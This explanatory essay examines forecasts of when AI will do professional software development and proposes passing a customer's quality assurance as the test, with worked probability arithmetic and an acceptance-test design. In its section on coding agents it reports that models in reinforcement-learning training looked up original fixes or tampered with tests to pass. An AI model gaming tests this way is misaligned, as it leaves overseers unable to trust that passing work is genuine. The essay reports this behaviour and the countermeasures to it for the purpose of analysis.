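# When AI Will Do Professional Software Development: Forecasts and the Test of Passing Quality Assurance

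## Software requirements, quality assurance and coding agents: the background

Software development is the work of turning a need into a running computer program and keeping that program useful. Besides writing code, developers work out what the program should do, test it, review one another's changes, release it and repair it for years. AI systems now write a large share of the code, but forecasts of when they will do the rest of the job differ widely, partly because forecasters mean different things by "the job". One natural test is the one human teams already face, in which a customer provides written requirements, the team delivers software, and the customer accepts or rejects it after its own quality assurance. Judging a forecast about that test requires some knowledge of how software gets from a request to a release.

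### From request to release

In Stack Overflow's *The hardest part of building software is not coding, it's requirements* (2023), a developer recalls a program that let shoppers configure custom products on e-commerce sites. The client wanted it to show terms and conditions that varied with the type of product and, for legal reasons, with the customer's US state.

The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a reference work on generally accepted practice in software engineering, distinguishes the clients who pay for software from the customers who decide whether to put it into service and the users who work with it. All of them can impose requirements, and so can regulators. Analysts or developers draw out these requirements through interviews, workshops and rough prototypes. This is difficult because people often leave out what seems obvious to them.

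The result is a requirements specification, the written statement of what the software must do and how well. Each requirement should have only one possible reading, and there should be a clear way to show whether the software meets it. Many teams attach acceptance criteria, the conditions under which the client will accept the feature. One for the shop might be: "Given a customer in Ohio who has chosen a made-to-measure door, when she reaches the checkout, then the page shows the Ohio terms for made-to-measure goods." Teams on older "waterfall" projects write nearly all of this before any code, while agile teams write it piece by piece as they build.

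A developer then designs the feature, writes the code and usually submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. Who tests the result varies. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, recommends that in most projects developers test the individual components, a test team tests the whole system, and representatives of the business run the acceptance tests. If the client is satisfied, the feature goes live. During maintenance, developers fix faults and adapt the program to new laws or operating systems, and each change risks breaking something that worked. These developers often did not write the original code. They can run it to find out what it does, but they need the specification to find out what it was meant to do.

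In the terms-and-conditions feature, the developer noticed that a shopper could choose one product type, receive the right terms, and later pick a different product type with its ready-made terms. This violated a requirement the client had signed, but the same client executive had explicitly asked for the ability to override the terms. When the developer asked whether to remove that ability, the executive replied that the problem would never happen. A few weeks before launch, one of the client's testers reported it as a defect.

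The client had asked for two incompatible things, and the one person who could have resolved the conflict dismissed it. Nobody had programmed badly, and the repair was easy. An AI working from the same signed document would have faced the same contradiction. To do better than the developer, it would have had to notice the problem, ask about it, and press for a better answer.

### How much of the job is writing code

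Software developers spend only a small part of their working time writing code. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, asked 484 developers at Microsoft how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities in the previous working week. Coding took about 11% of the time, meetings and other communication 12%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing pull requests 5%. The exact figures deserve little weight because the survey covered one company in the middle of a security drive, and only 8% of the developers invited gave complete answers. Other estimates are similar, though. Amazon Web Services said that developers report about an hour of coding a day, according to Lake (2024), in *Amazon says developers spend ‘just one hour per day’ on actual coding*, and ITC.ua (2025) reported a survey by the research firm IDC that put application development at 16% of working time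 in 2024.

*Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a much higher figure from a 2025 survey, in which coding took more than 60% of developers' time when "coding" included debugging, refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and similar work. A forecaster who uses the wrong figure will badly misjudge how much AI could speed up development. If AI did all the coding instantly and nothing else about the job changed, a developer who codes for 11% of the week would finish the same work in 89% of the time, a speedup of 1/0.89, or about 1.12. At 60%, the speedup would be 1/0.4, or 2.5.

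These surveys date from 2024 and 2025, and the job has changed since. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants in October 2024 and again six months later. About 82% said they spent less time writing code, and their work had shifted modestly towards checking. Vella and Blincoe propose calling the work of directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting it "supervisory engineering work". By the middle of 2026 the shift had gone much further. More than 15,000 professional developers answered the survey behind JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they said that AI agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright and that they had written about 27% entirely by hand. These figures are self-reported and rough, since respondents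 chose from ranges and the average shares add up to more than 100%.

Faster coding has not necessarily meant faster delivery. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) describes a June 2026 retreat where senior practitioners reported that developers' output had risen sharply but overall delivery time had not improved. They said that teams were waiting for decisions and clear specifications, and that agents produced code faster than anyone could come to trust it. These are practitioners' accounts, not measurements, but they are consistent with the arithmetic above.

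### What quality assurance covers

People often use "testing" and "quality assurance" (QA) as synonyms. ISTQB distinguishes testing, which looks for faults in a product, from QA in the strict sense, which concerns the process, on the theory that a good process, correctly followed, yields a good product. *On Using Artificial Intelligence in Software Quality Assurance* (Ouaarous, Hilal and Mezrioui) treats testing as one QA activity alongside reviews of the requirements and the design, acceptance tests by users, and checks that people have the right skills and follow the agreed procedures. For forecasting, it is useful to define QA broadly, as the set of checks by which an organisation decides that software meets its requirements and is fit to release.

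Those checks have two aims. Verification means checking that the software meets its specification, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs in the setting where they will use it. Software can pass verification and fail validation if a team builds exactly what the specification describes but nobody wants the result. *Quality Assurance, Errors, and AI* (Loukides, 2024) argues that the most important bugs arise when somebody misunderstands the specification, or faithfully implements one that does not reflect what the customer needed. Loukides doubts that an AI could ever judge how a specification relates to the intention behind it. "Ever" is a strong claim, but the distinction between verification and validation matters for any forecast. If the customer supplies a complete and correct specification, the remaining work is mostly verification. Human teams rarely get one, and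 customers hold them responsible for validation too.

A unit test exercises one small component in isolation. For example, it might pass "Ohio" and "made-to-measure" to the function that selects the terms, then compare the answer with the right one. Developers normally write and run unit tests themselves. A system test exercises the whole program, from the shopper's first click to the final order. An acceptance test decides whether the delivered software meets a requirement, by a standard the parties agreed on beforehand, and ideally the intended users carry it out. A regression test shows whether a change has broken something that worked before. Teams rerun their regression tests after every change and add to them with every release, so these tests are well suited to automation. It helps if the tester is somewhat independent of the developer, because a developer who misread a requirement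 is likely to repeat the mistake in the test. Tests can reveal defects, but passing them doesn't prove that none remain.

Non-functional requirements concern how software behaves rather than what it does, such as how fast it responds, how well it resists attack and how easily another developer can change it. The IEEE Computer Society distinguishes the two kinds of requirement by supposing a computer with infinite speed, unlimited memory, no cost and no failures. The requirements that would still have to be stated for that computer are functional, and all the others are non-functional. The shop's client would still have to say which terms go with which state, but would not need to say that the page must load within a second on a busy day. A program can pass every functional test and still deserve rejection because it fails a non-functional requirement. Ease of maintenance is particularly hard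 to test because running the program does not reveal it, so somebody has to read the code or analyse it with a tool.

### Why software ships with known defects

A defect is an observable difference between what software should do and what it does. Teams grade defects by severity, or how much harm they cause, typically on a scale from cosmetic to critical. A misspelt word in the shop's terms is cosmetic, but showing an Ohio customer the terms for another state might lead to a lawsuit. Risk also depends on how often a defect occurs, so a serious defect that almost nobody triggers may matter less than a moderate one that affects every customer.

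Before testing begins, a team normally sets exit criteria, the conditions for declaring testing finished. They can cover the share of the code that the tests exercise and the number of defects still open. For example, a team might allow no critical defects and up to twenty cosmetic ones. ISTQB also counts running out of time or money as a legitimate reason to stop testing, provided the stakeholders have reviewed and accepted the risk of going live.

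Accepting imperfect software can be reasonable, because nobody can test every combination of inputs to a sizeable program, and perfection gets expensive quickly. A website that works 99% of the time is down for 87.6 hours a year, while one that works 99.9999% of the time is down for about 31.5 seconds. The developer writing for Stack Overflow points out that the cost climbs steeply with each extra nine. A sandwich shop has no reason to pay for the last few. According to the IEEE Computer Society, numerical targets in specifications are usually somewhat arbitrary, and software that narrowly misses one still has most of its value.

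Passing QA therefore depends on the organisation as well as on the code. The same program might pass at a start-up and fail at a maker of pacemakers. Human teams do not produce bug-free software either, so a fair comparison applies the same exit criteria to the AI as to a human team on the same project.

### How coding agents work

A coding agent is a large language model joined to a harness, the surrounding program that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) defines the term roughly this way and dates the mainstream use of such tools to February 2025, when the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Code. The agent works in a loop of gathering information, acting and checking the result. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent might run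 the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit the code and run the tests again. It can chain dozens of such actions, and the user can interrupt at any point. In the simplest arrangement, which Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes, the loop ends when the model itself judges that it has finished or needs more information.

Fast automatic tests suit this loop well. Within seconds, the agent learns whether its last edit worked and, if not, gets an error message it can use for the next one. It can try many times without a person checking its work. Where no such test exists, the agent must rely on its own judgement or wait for a human's.

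Developers also use the same tests to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Developers therefore need to judge millions of attempts at little expense. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team that builds language models for the Chinese company Alibaba does this. The team takes a pull request that fixed a known problem in a public project and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It then restores the project to its state before the fix and asks the model to solve the problem. A script runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The team checks the script by confirming that it returns fail for the broken version and pass for the version with the human fix.

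Code that passes these tests may still not do what the user wanted, and training rewards a model for passing by any means. Some models looked up the original fix or tampered with the tests. When the Qwen Team filtered out badly designed tasks and monitored its model's behaviour, the share of benchmark tasks the model passed by cheating fell from about 29% to under 1%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40% to 61%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related precaution, in which an agent deliberately tries to write wrong or incomplete solutions that pass the tests, to expose gaps in them.

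Better tests help, but they do not remove the underlying difficulty. The Qwen Team considers automatic tests cheap and fairly hard to fool, but says they cover only a small part of what users intend, while expert human review covers far more but cannot scale. Agents are therefore likely to improve faster at work that a machine can check, such as making a failing test pass, than at work that a person must evaluate, and QA includes a lot of both.

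### How to read a forecast of a date

A forecast such as "AI will do this by 2030" usually summarizes a probability distribution, which gives the chance that the event will have happened by each date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 90% by the end of 2045. The median forecast is the end of 2030, which means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before that date as after it. It does not mean the forecaster predicts that the event will happen in 2030. The median alone also doesn't show how confident a forecaster is. Another forecaster might have the same median but put the 10% and 90% dates at 2029 and 2032, which is a far more confident forecast.

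Distributions of this kind are usually skewed toward later dates, because the event cannot happen in the past but could be decades late or never happen. The average date therefore tends to fall later than the median, and if the forecaster gives "never" any probability, there is no meaningful average. This is one reason forecasters prefer to quote medians. A single outcome seldom proves a forecaster wrong. If the event in the example happened in 2034, it would not contradict the forecast, which gave even odds to a date after 2030. A fairer test is how much probability the forecaster placed near the true date, preferably over many forecasts.

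Many forecasts also depend on conditions that readers easily forget, such as no government or company deliberately slowing AI development. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a one-in-four chance. The overall probability is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 50%. A reader who repeats the 60% without its condition overstates the forecaster's overall probability by 10 percentage points.

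Which forecast date to use depends on the decision. A student choosing a degree, or a company signing a ten-year contract for software maintenance, could lose more if such AI arrives early than if it arrives late. For them, the date by which the forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival may matter more than the median.

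## Choosing a threshold: the definitions forecasters have used

A forecast date is of little use unless the event is defined. An early example is *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016), a question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The 170 users who answered gave a median date of 16 November 2026, with a quarter of the probability before 27 March 2023 and a quarter after July 2032. Metaculus declared the answer to be 7 July 2021, more than five years before the median and over twenty months before the lower quartile.

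In 2021 no AI could turn a requirements specification into a finished product. OpenAI's paper on Codex, a model that wrote short Python functions from English descriptions, appeared on that same 7 July. If Codex settled the question, "programs that write programs" meant much less than the question's title suggests, and the 2026 median was never a forecast of when programming would end as a job.

Early resolutions were common on Metaculus at the time. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* counted 41 questions about the date of some AI event, of which seven had resolved. Six of the seven resolved early, five of them before the forecasters' lower quartile. The first questions to resolve are bound to be mostly early ones, and 34 were still open, so these results don't prove that forecasters were too cautious. Forecasters had given four questions a 25% to 50% chance of resolving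 by then, and one had resolved, which is about what they expected.

### Puzzles and rulebooks

The narrowest definitions cover problems that somebody else has already specified precisely. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level...* (2021) covers programming-contest problems, which the AI must solve on its first attempt. In March 2025, the median of its 139 forecasters was 2027, with the middle half of the probability between 2025 and 2029. Contest problems have right answers and no client, and nobody has to maintain the solutions.

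In *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?*, the Metaculus user Anthony set a task somewhat closer to real development, turning written rules into a working program. The question's subject tags include the card games *Magic: The Gathering* and *Hearthstone*. Each card in these games has a sentence or two of rules that can change how other cards work, and *Magic* tournaments employ judges to settle disputes about what the text means. The programmer therefore has to interpret the rules as well as translate them into code, though the rules are published and fairly complete. When the question closed, the median forecast among 108 forecasters was 63%. It was still unresolved in late 2024.

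### Ten thousand lines

The software criterion that forecasters have reused most comes from a sceptic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI* (2022), he offered Musk a $100,000 bet on whether artificial general intelligence would exist by 2029. Marcus listed five things that AI would not be able to do in that year, and Musk would win if AI did at least three. The fourth was to reliably write "bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from an ordinary-language specification or conversation with a non-expert user. Gluing together code from existing libraries would not count.

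Each part of this definition has a problem. Human teams do not meet the bug-free standard, and tests cannot confirm it. "Reliably" has no numerical threshold. Professional developers routinely use libraries, so a strict reading of the ban on gluing them together excludes normal good practice. A minimum line count favours wordy code over compact code that does the same job.

Another Metaculus question, *When will a free and public AI be able to write working...* (LordNPython, 2023), required programs five times as long, at 50,000 lines, but they only had to be "working". The median forecast among 38 forecasters was 28 July 2026 when Metaculus annulled the question in June 2024. "Free and public" is an odd condition for anyone interested in capability, because a company could sell such a system for years before a free one appeared.

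Marcus's own sentence also became a Metaculus question, with a deadline of 2030. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 90% chance in about October 2024 and, according to Metaculus figures from November 2025, 95%. Strangely, they rated bug-free programs of this size much more likely than the reliable coding of described rules, which looks like an easier task and has the same deadline. The 63% for the rules question may date from when that question closed, and so reflect older AI, or many forecasters may have read "bug-free" generously. Either way, a difference between two of these percentages need not mean that one task is harder than the other.

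In December 2024, Marcus put the same coding task into a wager with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms, which cover ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, which the two men suggest should mean about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can count even if no product does it. These terms are more careful than the original letter's, but a system that needed $1 million for every 10,000 lines of code would still pass, and it would threaten few programmers' jobs.

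The outcome of the bet will be weak evidence about AI's coding ability, though, because the other nine tasks include Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Brundage could lose even if AI writes flawless software. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage...* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's original five tasks before 2030. These forecasts are compatible, though both are now old.

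Manifold is a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, and the person who writes a question usually decides the answer. *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code...* replaces Marcus's "bug-free", which the question's creator called silly and untestable, with a comparison to human programmers. The AI's program must have no more bugs than a human's, with some allowance for how serious the bugs are, and it may use libraries about as much as human programmers do. The creator would accept a test in which the AI asks follow-up questions, runs tests and submits more than once, roughly as a hired consultant would. The AI only has to handle ordinary projects such as websites, not highly secure code or an optimising compiler. Traders gave this an 80% chance in July 2025.

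A much shorter program can be a harder test. Manifold's *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able...* (2024) requires a "sophisticated" program written from a design document of up to 3,000 words. The title gives a minimum length of 2,000 lines, but the creator cut it to 500 during the discussion. The program must have a database, several user interfaces and several processes running at once. It must also combine the output of several advanced AI models, at least one of them less than thirty days old, so that the AI cannot rely on examples it saw in training. No human may help, and the result must meet every requirement in the document. The AI may make any number of attempts, but it has to pick out the successful one itself.

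Traders on Manifold gave this a 57% chance in July 2025 and a 12% chance that December. The probability fell partly because the deadline was closer. But the market's creator also reported spending hours going back and forth with each new model, which doesn't count as success under these rules. A user willing to spend those hours might have reported that AI could already do the job.

### How much of the work AI does

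Company executives, and surveys such as the one by JetBrains, often use the share of code that AI writes as their measure instead. *The End of the Coder?* reports that Boris Cherny of Anthropic put the figure at 100% for his own code. This share is easy to collect and rises as AI improves, but it sets no standard of quality and no limit on human help. An engineer who writes the specification, rejects four attempts and accepts the fifth can truthfully report that AI wrote all the code. James Ivers of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute says in the same article that "coding is often the easy part" of the job. AI could therefore write 100% of the code while nearly all software engineers remained employed.

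Two Manifold questions concern the work itself. In *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us in a year?*, the creator resolved the question YES but conceded that agents usually did not complete larger tasks satisfactorily. Even their small features were often wordier than an expert's, duplicated existing code or missed a pattern common in the project. The decision surprised one participant because the example looked to them more like a snippet than a real change to a live product.

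Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* required more. The AI had to work from emails, reported issues or a specification and do everything a new graduate would: edit the code, write tests, submit pull requests, and discuss testing and requirements with managers. The question resolved NO in January 2026. Being able to write small features was not enough to do a junior developer's job, at least in the judgement of the two people who set these questions.

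### Replacing an AI company's engineers

The broadest definitions come from forecasters who care about software development mainly because it could speed up AI research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. The AI does not have to decide which experiments are worth running. The company must be able to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, and each agent must on average finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer. Taken literally, this requires 900 times the capacity of a same-sized staff made up entirely of copies of that engineer.

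Such a system would do far more than replace the existing staff. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, has since moved to a weaker milestone called the Automated Coder, which is an AI that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using for coding. A footnote in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this more exactly by comparing a company that has human coders and no AI with one that has AI coders and no human ones, where the AI may use 5% of the company's computing power. The AI is an Automated Coder if the second company would progress as fast as the first.

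This definition compares total output, so the AI need not match people on every task. It could be very bad at a tenth of the work and still qualify through speed and volume elsewhere, and the company would then have good reason to keep some engineers. Meeting this threshold would not necessarily mean the end of human programming.

This threshold is also hard to observe. A reader objected to AI Futures Project that no company actually faces a choice between its engineers and its AI, because a company that gave up either would fall behind and probably fail. If two forecasters disagreed about whether the milestone had arrived, they could not settle it by observation. The project accepted these weaknesses in its reply but said that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. Another reader suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with what it pays its software engineers. An outsider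 might be able to measure this, although prices and fashion affect it too.

This ambiguity leads to disagreement even within the AI Futures Project. Its forecasters have set the threshold using the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. By the spring of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was that an Automated Coder needs an 80% time horizon of one year. Lifland's was 125 years. Some of the gap comes from disagreement about how reliable the AI must be, and some from how to count the hours when many people work on one task in parallel. The project calculated that replacing one estimate with the other moves the expected arrival by about fourteen months. It now gives more weight to measured speedups, partly because it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to the milestone.

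Traders on Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans in coding ability by January 2027?* had a similar problem. The creator explained in the comments that the AI would have to replace any human developer in all technical work apart from AI research, including designing systems, setting priorities and fixing faults in live software. A trader replied that the written criteria had implied something else. The market stood at 32% in July 2025, and some traders had presumably bet on the assumption that the test was easier to meet.

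### The definitions compared

The table lists the definitions that have reasonably detailed terms, and also the threshold of passing quality assurance. "None" means the definition sets no such condition.

| Definition | Input given | Size of job | Human help allowed | Reliability | Cost limit | Judge | Later maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | Exact problem statement | One short program | None on the first try | Over 80% of problems | None | Contest tests | No |
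| 10,000 bug-free lines | Plain-language specification or talks with a non-expert | Over 10,000 lines | The non-expert's answers | "Reliably", with no bugs | None | Nobody named | No |
| The 2027 bet | As above | As above | As above, plus about ten person-weeks of effort | As above | About $1 million of computing | Agreed panel | No |
| "Reasonably" bug-free code | Plain-language specification | At least 10,000 lines | Answers to questions; resubmission | No more bugs than a human's code | None | Question's creator | No |
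| Sophisticated program | Design document of up to 3,000 words | 2,000 lines, later 500 | None | Every requirement met; unlimited tries | Access for under $50 | Question's creator | No |
| Entry-level coder | Emails, issues or a specification | A new graduate's tasks | Managers' feedback | None | None | Question's creator | Partly, through changes to existing code |
| Share of code | Anything | Any | Unlimited | None | None | Usually the developers themselves | Counts as code like any other |
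| Superhuman coder | Any coding task in AI research | Whatever the best engineer can do | Choice of experiments | Matches the best engineer | 5% of computing, for 30 times the agents at 30 times the speed | Nobody named | Yes, for the company's code |
| Automated Coder | An AI company's coding work | All of it | No human coders | Same overall progress as human coders without AI | 5% of computing | Nobody; the comparison is hypothetical | Yes, for the company's code |
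| Passing QA | Requirements specification | Whatever the customer orders | Must be fixed | The customer's exit criteria | Must be fixed | The customer's QA | Only as far as QA checks it |

### One system, several verdicts

In March 2026 a researcher at METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to program two turn-based games whose rules are thoroughly documented online. The researcher guessed that the full tasks would take an experienced engineer a few months, and so cut them down to the core mechanics, playable as text in a terminal. The researcher was surprised that the model produced mostly playable versions of both, but they were very rough, and about two hours of play with each revealed many gaps.

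A generous judge might say that this model could code described rules, but by Marcus's standard it plainly failed. Under the "reasonably bug-free" definition, the verdict would depend on which human's code was used for comparison, since a person's first draft of such a game would also have gaps. A paying customer's testers would have sent both games back, and the verdict would then have depended on what the model did with their list of defects. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but these definitions can still give different verdicts on the same model.

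The reliability a forecaster requires can change the forecast even when the type of task stays the same. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an AI safety researcher considered software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The researcher expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of such tasks at lengths that would take a person years or even decades. At 90% reliability, the expected length was more like hours or days. The same system could therefore meet a threshold of years of work at 50% reliability but miss a threshold of one week at 90%.

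People who write forecasting questions often notice problems with their thresholds too late. Manifold's *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line codebase before 2026?* required 95% average reliability. One trader thought a system that good would eliminate 90% of software engineering jobs overnight. Another asked whether a single hand-picked example would be enough, and how many lines a human could correct before the attempt no longer counted.

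### Passing QA as the threshold

None of these definitions mentions quality assurance by name, but several imply it. A program that must meet every requirement in a design document has to pass something like an acceptance test, and the "reasonably bug-free" question comes close to describing a customer who hires a contractor and checks the work. Using "passing QA" as the threshold makes that standard explicit. This threshold is broader than writing a correct program once, because the checks cover non-functional requirements and whether the software suits its users. It is still narrower than the superhuman coder, since the AI only has to write ordinary business software and doesn't have to be fast.

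The main advantage of using quality assurance as the threshold is that human work already has to pass it. Nobody has to decide whether bug-free software is possible, because the organisation has already decided which defects it will tolerate. People can also observe the result, since a customer either accepts or rejects the delivery and leaves a record of the decision. This makes it a much better threshold than one that depends on a choice between engineers and AI that no company will ever make. If the software is fit to release, it also should not matter whether the AI wrote every line or assembled half of it from libraries, so forecasters no longer have to argue about what Marcus meant by "gluing".

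One serious objection is that QA differs too much between firms for "passes QA" to be a single threshold, so AI could pass in one industry many years before another. A forecaster can address this by naming the kind of software and customer, but the forecast then covers less of the profession.

A harder problem is that someone else has written the requirements, and a detailed enough specification already contains much of the design. A reader of AI Futures Project distinguished two cases. In the first, a programmer plans a component, prepares the project and has the AI fill it in. In the second, a manager asks for the system to do something, and the AI does the planning too. Both could produce software that passes QA, but only the second makes the programmer unnecessary.

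To estimate this gap, Lifland and Jurkovic imagined an AI that can handle month-long projects in large codebases when given clear instructions and ready-made unit tests. They then estimated how much longer it would take before AI could do the same from a vague description without the tests. Lifland's median was 6 months of progress at the 2024 rate, with an 80% interval from under one month to 45. Jurkovic's median was 3 months, and professional forecasters at FutureSearch estimated about 18. These are educated guesses about AI research code, but they suggest that the quality of the specification could shift a forecast by a few months to several years.

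A threshold also needs a rule for rework. Customers return software to human teams too, so a single rejection should not count as failure. But if the number of rounds is unlimited, almost anything passes eventually. An AI with an independent 50% chance of passing each time it submits would pass within four rounds about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375). Real attempts are not independent, because each rejection comes with a list of defects, which means the customer's testers are doing part of the development. An AI that needs ten rounds where a human team needs two has shifted work onto the customer, even if the customer eventually accepts both deliveries.

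These objections are reasons to spell out the threshold's terms, but they don't seem serious enough to abandon it. A usable version might be that AI, working from specifications by a client's own analysts, delivers business web applications of around 10,000 lines that pass the client's usual QA in at least 80% of projects. The AI would take no more rounds of QA and cost no more than the human team the client would otherwise hire, and people would only answer its questions and test what it delivers. The 80% and the 10,000 lines are arbitrary. Forecasters should be most reluctant to drop the limit on rounds, because without it the testers could end up doing the work that the AI was supposed to take over.

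## Designing an acceptance test for software written by AI

Suppose the claim is that AI can deliver business web applications that pass a client's usual QA in at least 80% of projects, with no more expense or rework than a human team would need. Testing it requires commissioning real software and checking the results. For example, a firm that rents out power tools might commission a website where customers reserve a tool, pay a deposit and settle any late fees, based on a specification of 60 requirements written by the firm's analysts.

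### The procedure

The analysts first settle the requirements and record, for each one, how to check it and how much harm a failure would do. Two people who did not write the specification then read it separately and note what the program should do in a few dozen awkward cases, such as a customer who returns a drill to the wrong branch. Where their answers differ, the analysts rewrite the requirement. After that, any change goes to every team in writing.

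Next, testers write acceptance tests that the AI will not see. The tests should operate the website as a customer would, because a test that relies on the name of an internal function will reject any program organised differently. The builders may see a few sample tests, but testers should keep the rest on a machine that the AI cannot access.

The testers then add checks that demonstrations tend to skip. A security specialist tries to open another customer's booking. A script simulates a busy Saturday and measures whether pages still load within the time the specification allows. To test for regressions, the firm orders a new feature some weeks after the first delivery, perhaps a discount for returning customers, and the testers rerun everything. A developer who has never seen the code can also make a small change and record how long it takes, which gives at least some evidence of how easy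 the code is to maintain.

Before building starts, the firm decides how many rounds of rework and how much human help to allow. It might allow two rounds and twenty questions, with one analyst answering in writing. The analyst can explain what the firm wants but cannot propose a design. Defect reports should describe what the customer saw and leave the builder to find the cause. If a person edits the code, the attempt no longer counts as the AI's.

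At least two human teams should build the same website under the same limits. This is the expensive step and the one evaluators will most want to drop, but without it nobody can tell whether an AI failed because of bad software or a bad test.

The testers should judge the programs blind. Someone gives each program a random label, removes the names and change history, and reformats the code, since AI-written code often has a recognisable style. At the end, the testers guess which programs the AI wrote. If they do much better than chance, the blinding failed and their more subjective verdicts should count for less.

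Finally, the firm needs a pass mark, which it should also choose before it sees any results. The mark should depend on the severity of the defects, as exit criteria for human teams already do.

### What sixty requirements do to the pass rate

Suppose a project has 60 requirements and an AI has a 99% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 60 is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. At 99.9% per requirement, the chance is 94%. To pass 80% of projects of this size, the AI would need about 99.6% per requirement.

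A forecaster who watches the score on individual requirements could therefore be badly surprised. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a chart, but it takes the AI from passing about half of such projects to passing nearly all of them. Even with a score of 95%, the AI would pass only about one project in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

The pass mark matters almost as much. Suppose a failure would be critical for 10 of the requirements (such as charging the right card), serious for 20 and cosmetic for 30. The firm allows no critical failures, up to one serious failure and up to three cosmetic ones. The same AI, which meets each requirement 99% of the time, would then pass with a probability of about 0.904 × 0.983 × 0.9998, or 89%, rather than 55%.

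Rework also helps. If one round repairs nine in ten failures and breaks nothing else, the chance of meeting each requirement rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of meeting all 60 rises to 94%. It is optimistic to assume that repairs break nothing else, so the testers rerun the whole suite after each round.

The simple formula also assumes that requirements fail independently, which is probably false. An AI that mishandles dates, for example, will get both reservations and late fees wrong. When failures cluster like this, a perfect delivery is more likely at the same average score. In the extreme case where the 60 requirements form 20 groups of three that always pass or fail together, the 99% AI would meet them all 82% of the time. The formula is therefore best treated as a warning about long specifications rather than as a prediction.

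### How many projects to run

One successful website shows that the AI can succeed, but it is little evidence of how often it would. An AI with a true failure rate of 20% would still pass 14 projects in a row about 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴), so 14 straight passes, but not 13, are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 20%. Showing that it is below 10% takes 29 straight passes, and below 1% takes 299. Dividing three by the failure rate gives roughly the number of passes needed.

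An AI whose true pass rate is 90%, well above the 80% threshold, would still pass 14 projects in a row only 23% of the time. A failure in the series is therefore poor evidence that the AI is below the threshold. The firm could instead plan for 22 projects with one failure allowed, which gives the same 95% confidence. It must choose that plan in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding projects until the AI passes.

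The projects also have to differ from one another and represent the work the forecast covers. Fourteen attempts at the tool-hire website would only measure how reliably the AI builds tool-hire websites. Having two human teams build all fourteen projects would be very expensive, so a sensible compromise might be to have them build four or five chosen at random. Almost nobody will commission 299 projects, so anyone who says that AI delivers whole applications with 99% reliability will probably be relying on records of ordinary commercial deliveries, without blinding or a human comparison.

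### Faults in the test

Correct software can fail a test when a requirement is ambiguous. The human teams tend to build different things from such a requirement, and each can point to the sentence that justifies its version. In practice the testers' reading prevails. A participant at the retreat that Thoughtworks described made the same point about conformance tests, which check a program against a specification, saying that the tests take precedence where the two differ. The fair remedy is to drop the disputed requirement for every team before unblinding the results.

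Some tests reject sound solutions even though the requirement is clear. For example, a tester might check for the exact words "Booking confirmed" when the specification only asked for a confirmation. OpenAI found faults of this kind when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The sign of such a fault is that competent human teams fail the test and a reader can find nothing wrong with their code. Most of these cases show up if the tests are run on the human versions first.

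Missed faults are harder to notice, because every test result looks good. Loukides points out that a test suite can itself contain errors, and that it is easy to write one that covers most of the code on paper but tests very little. Some faults are also inherently difficult to detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs in which a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. These rarely cause a crash or any other failure that automated tools recognise. For example, a tool-hire site could double-book a cement mixer without crashing or reporting an error.

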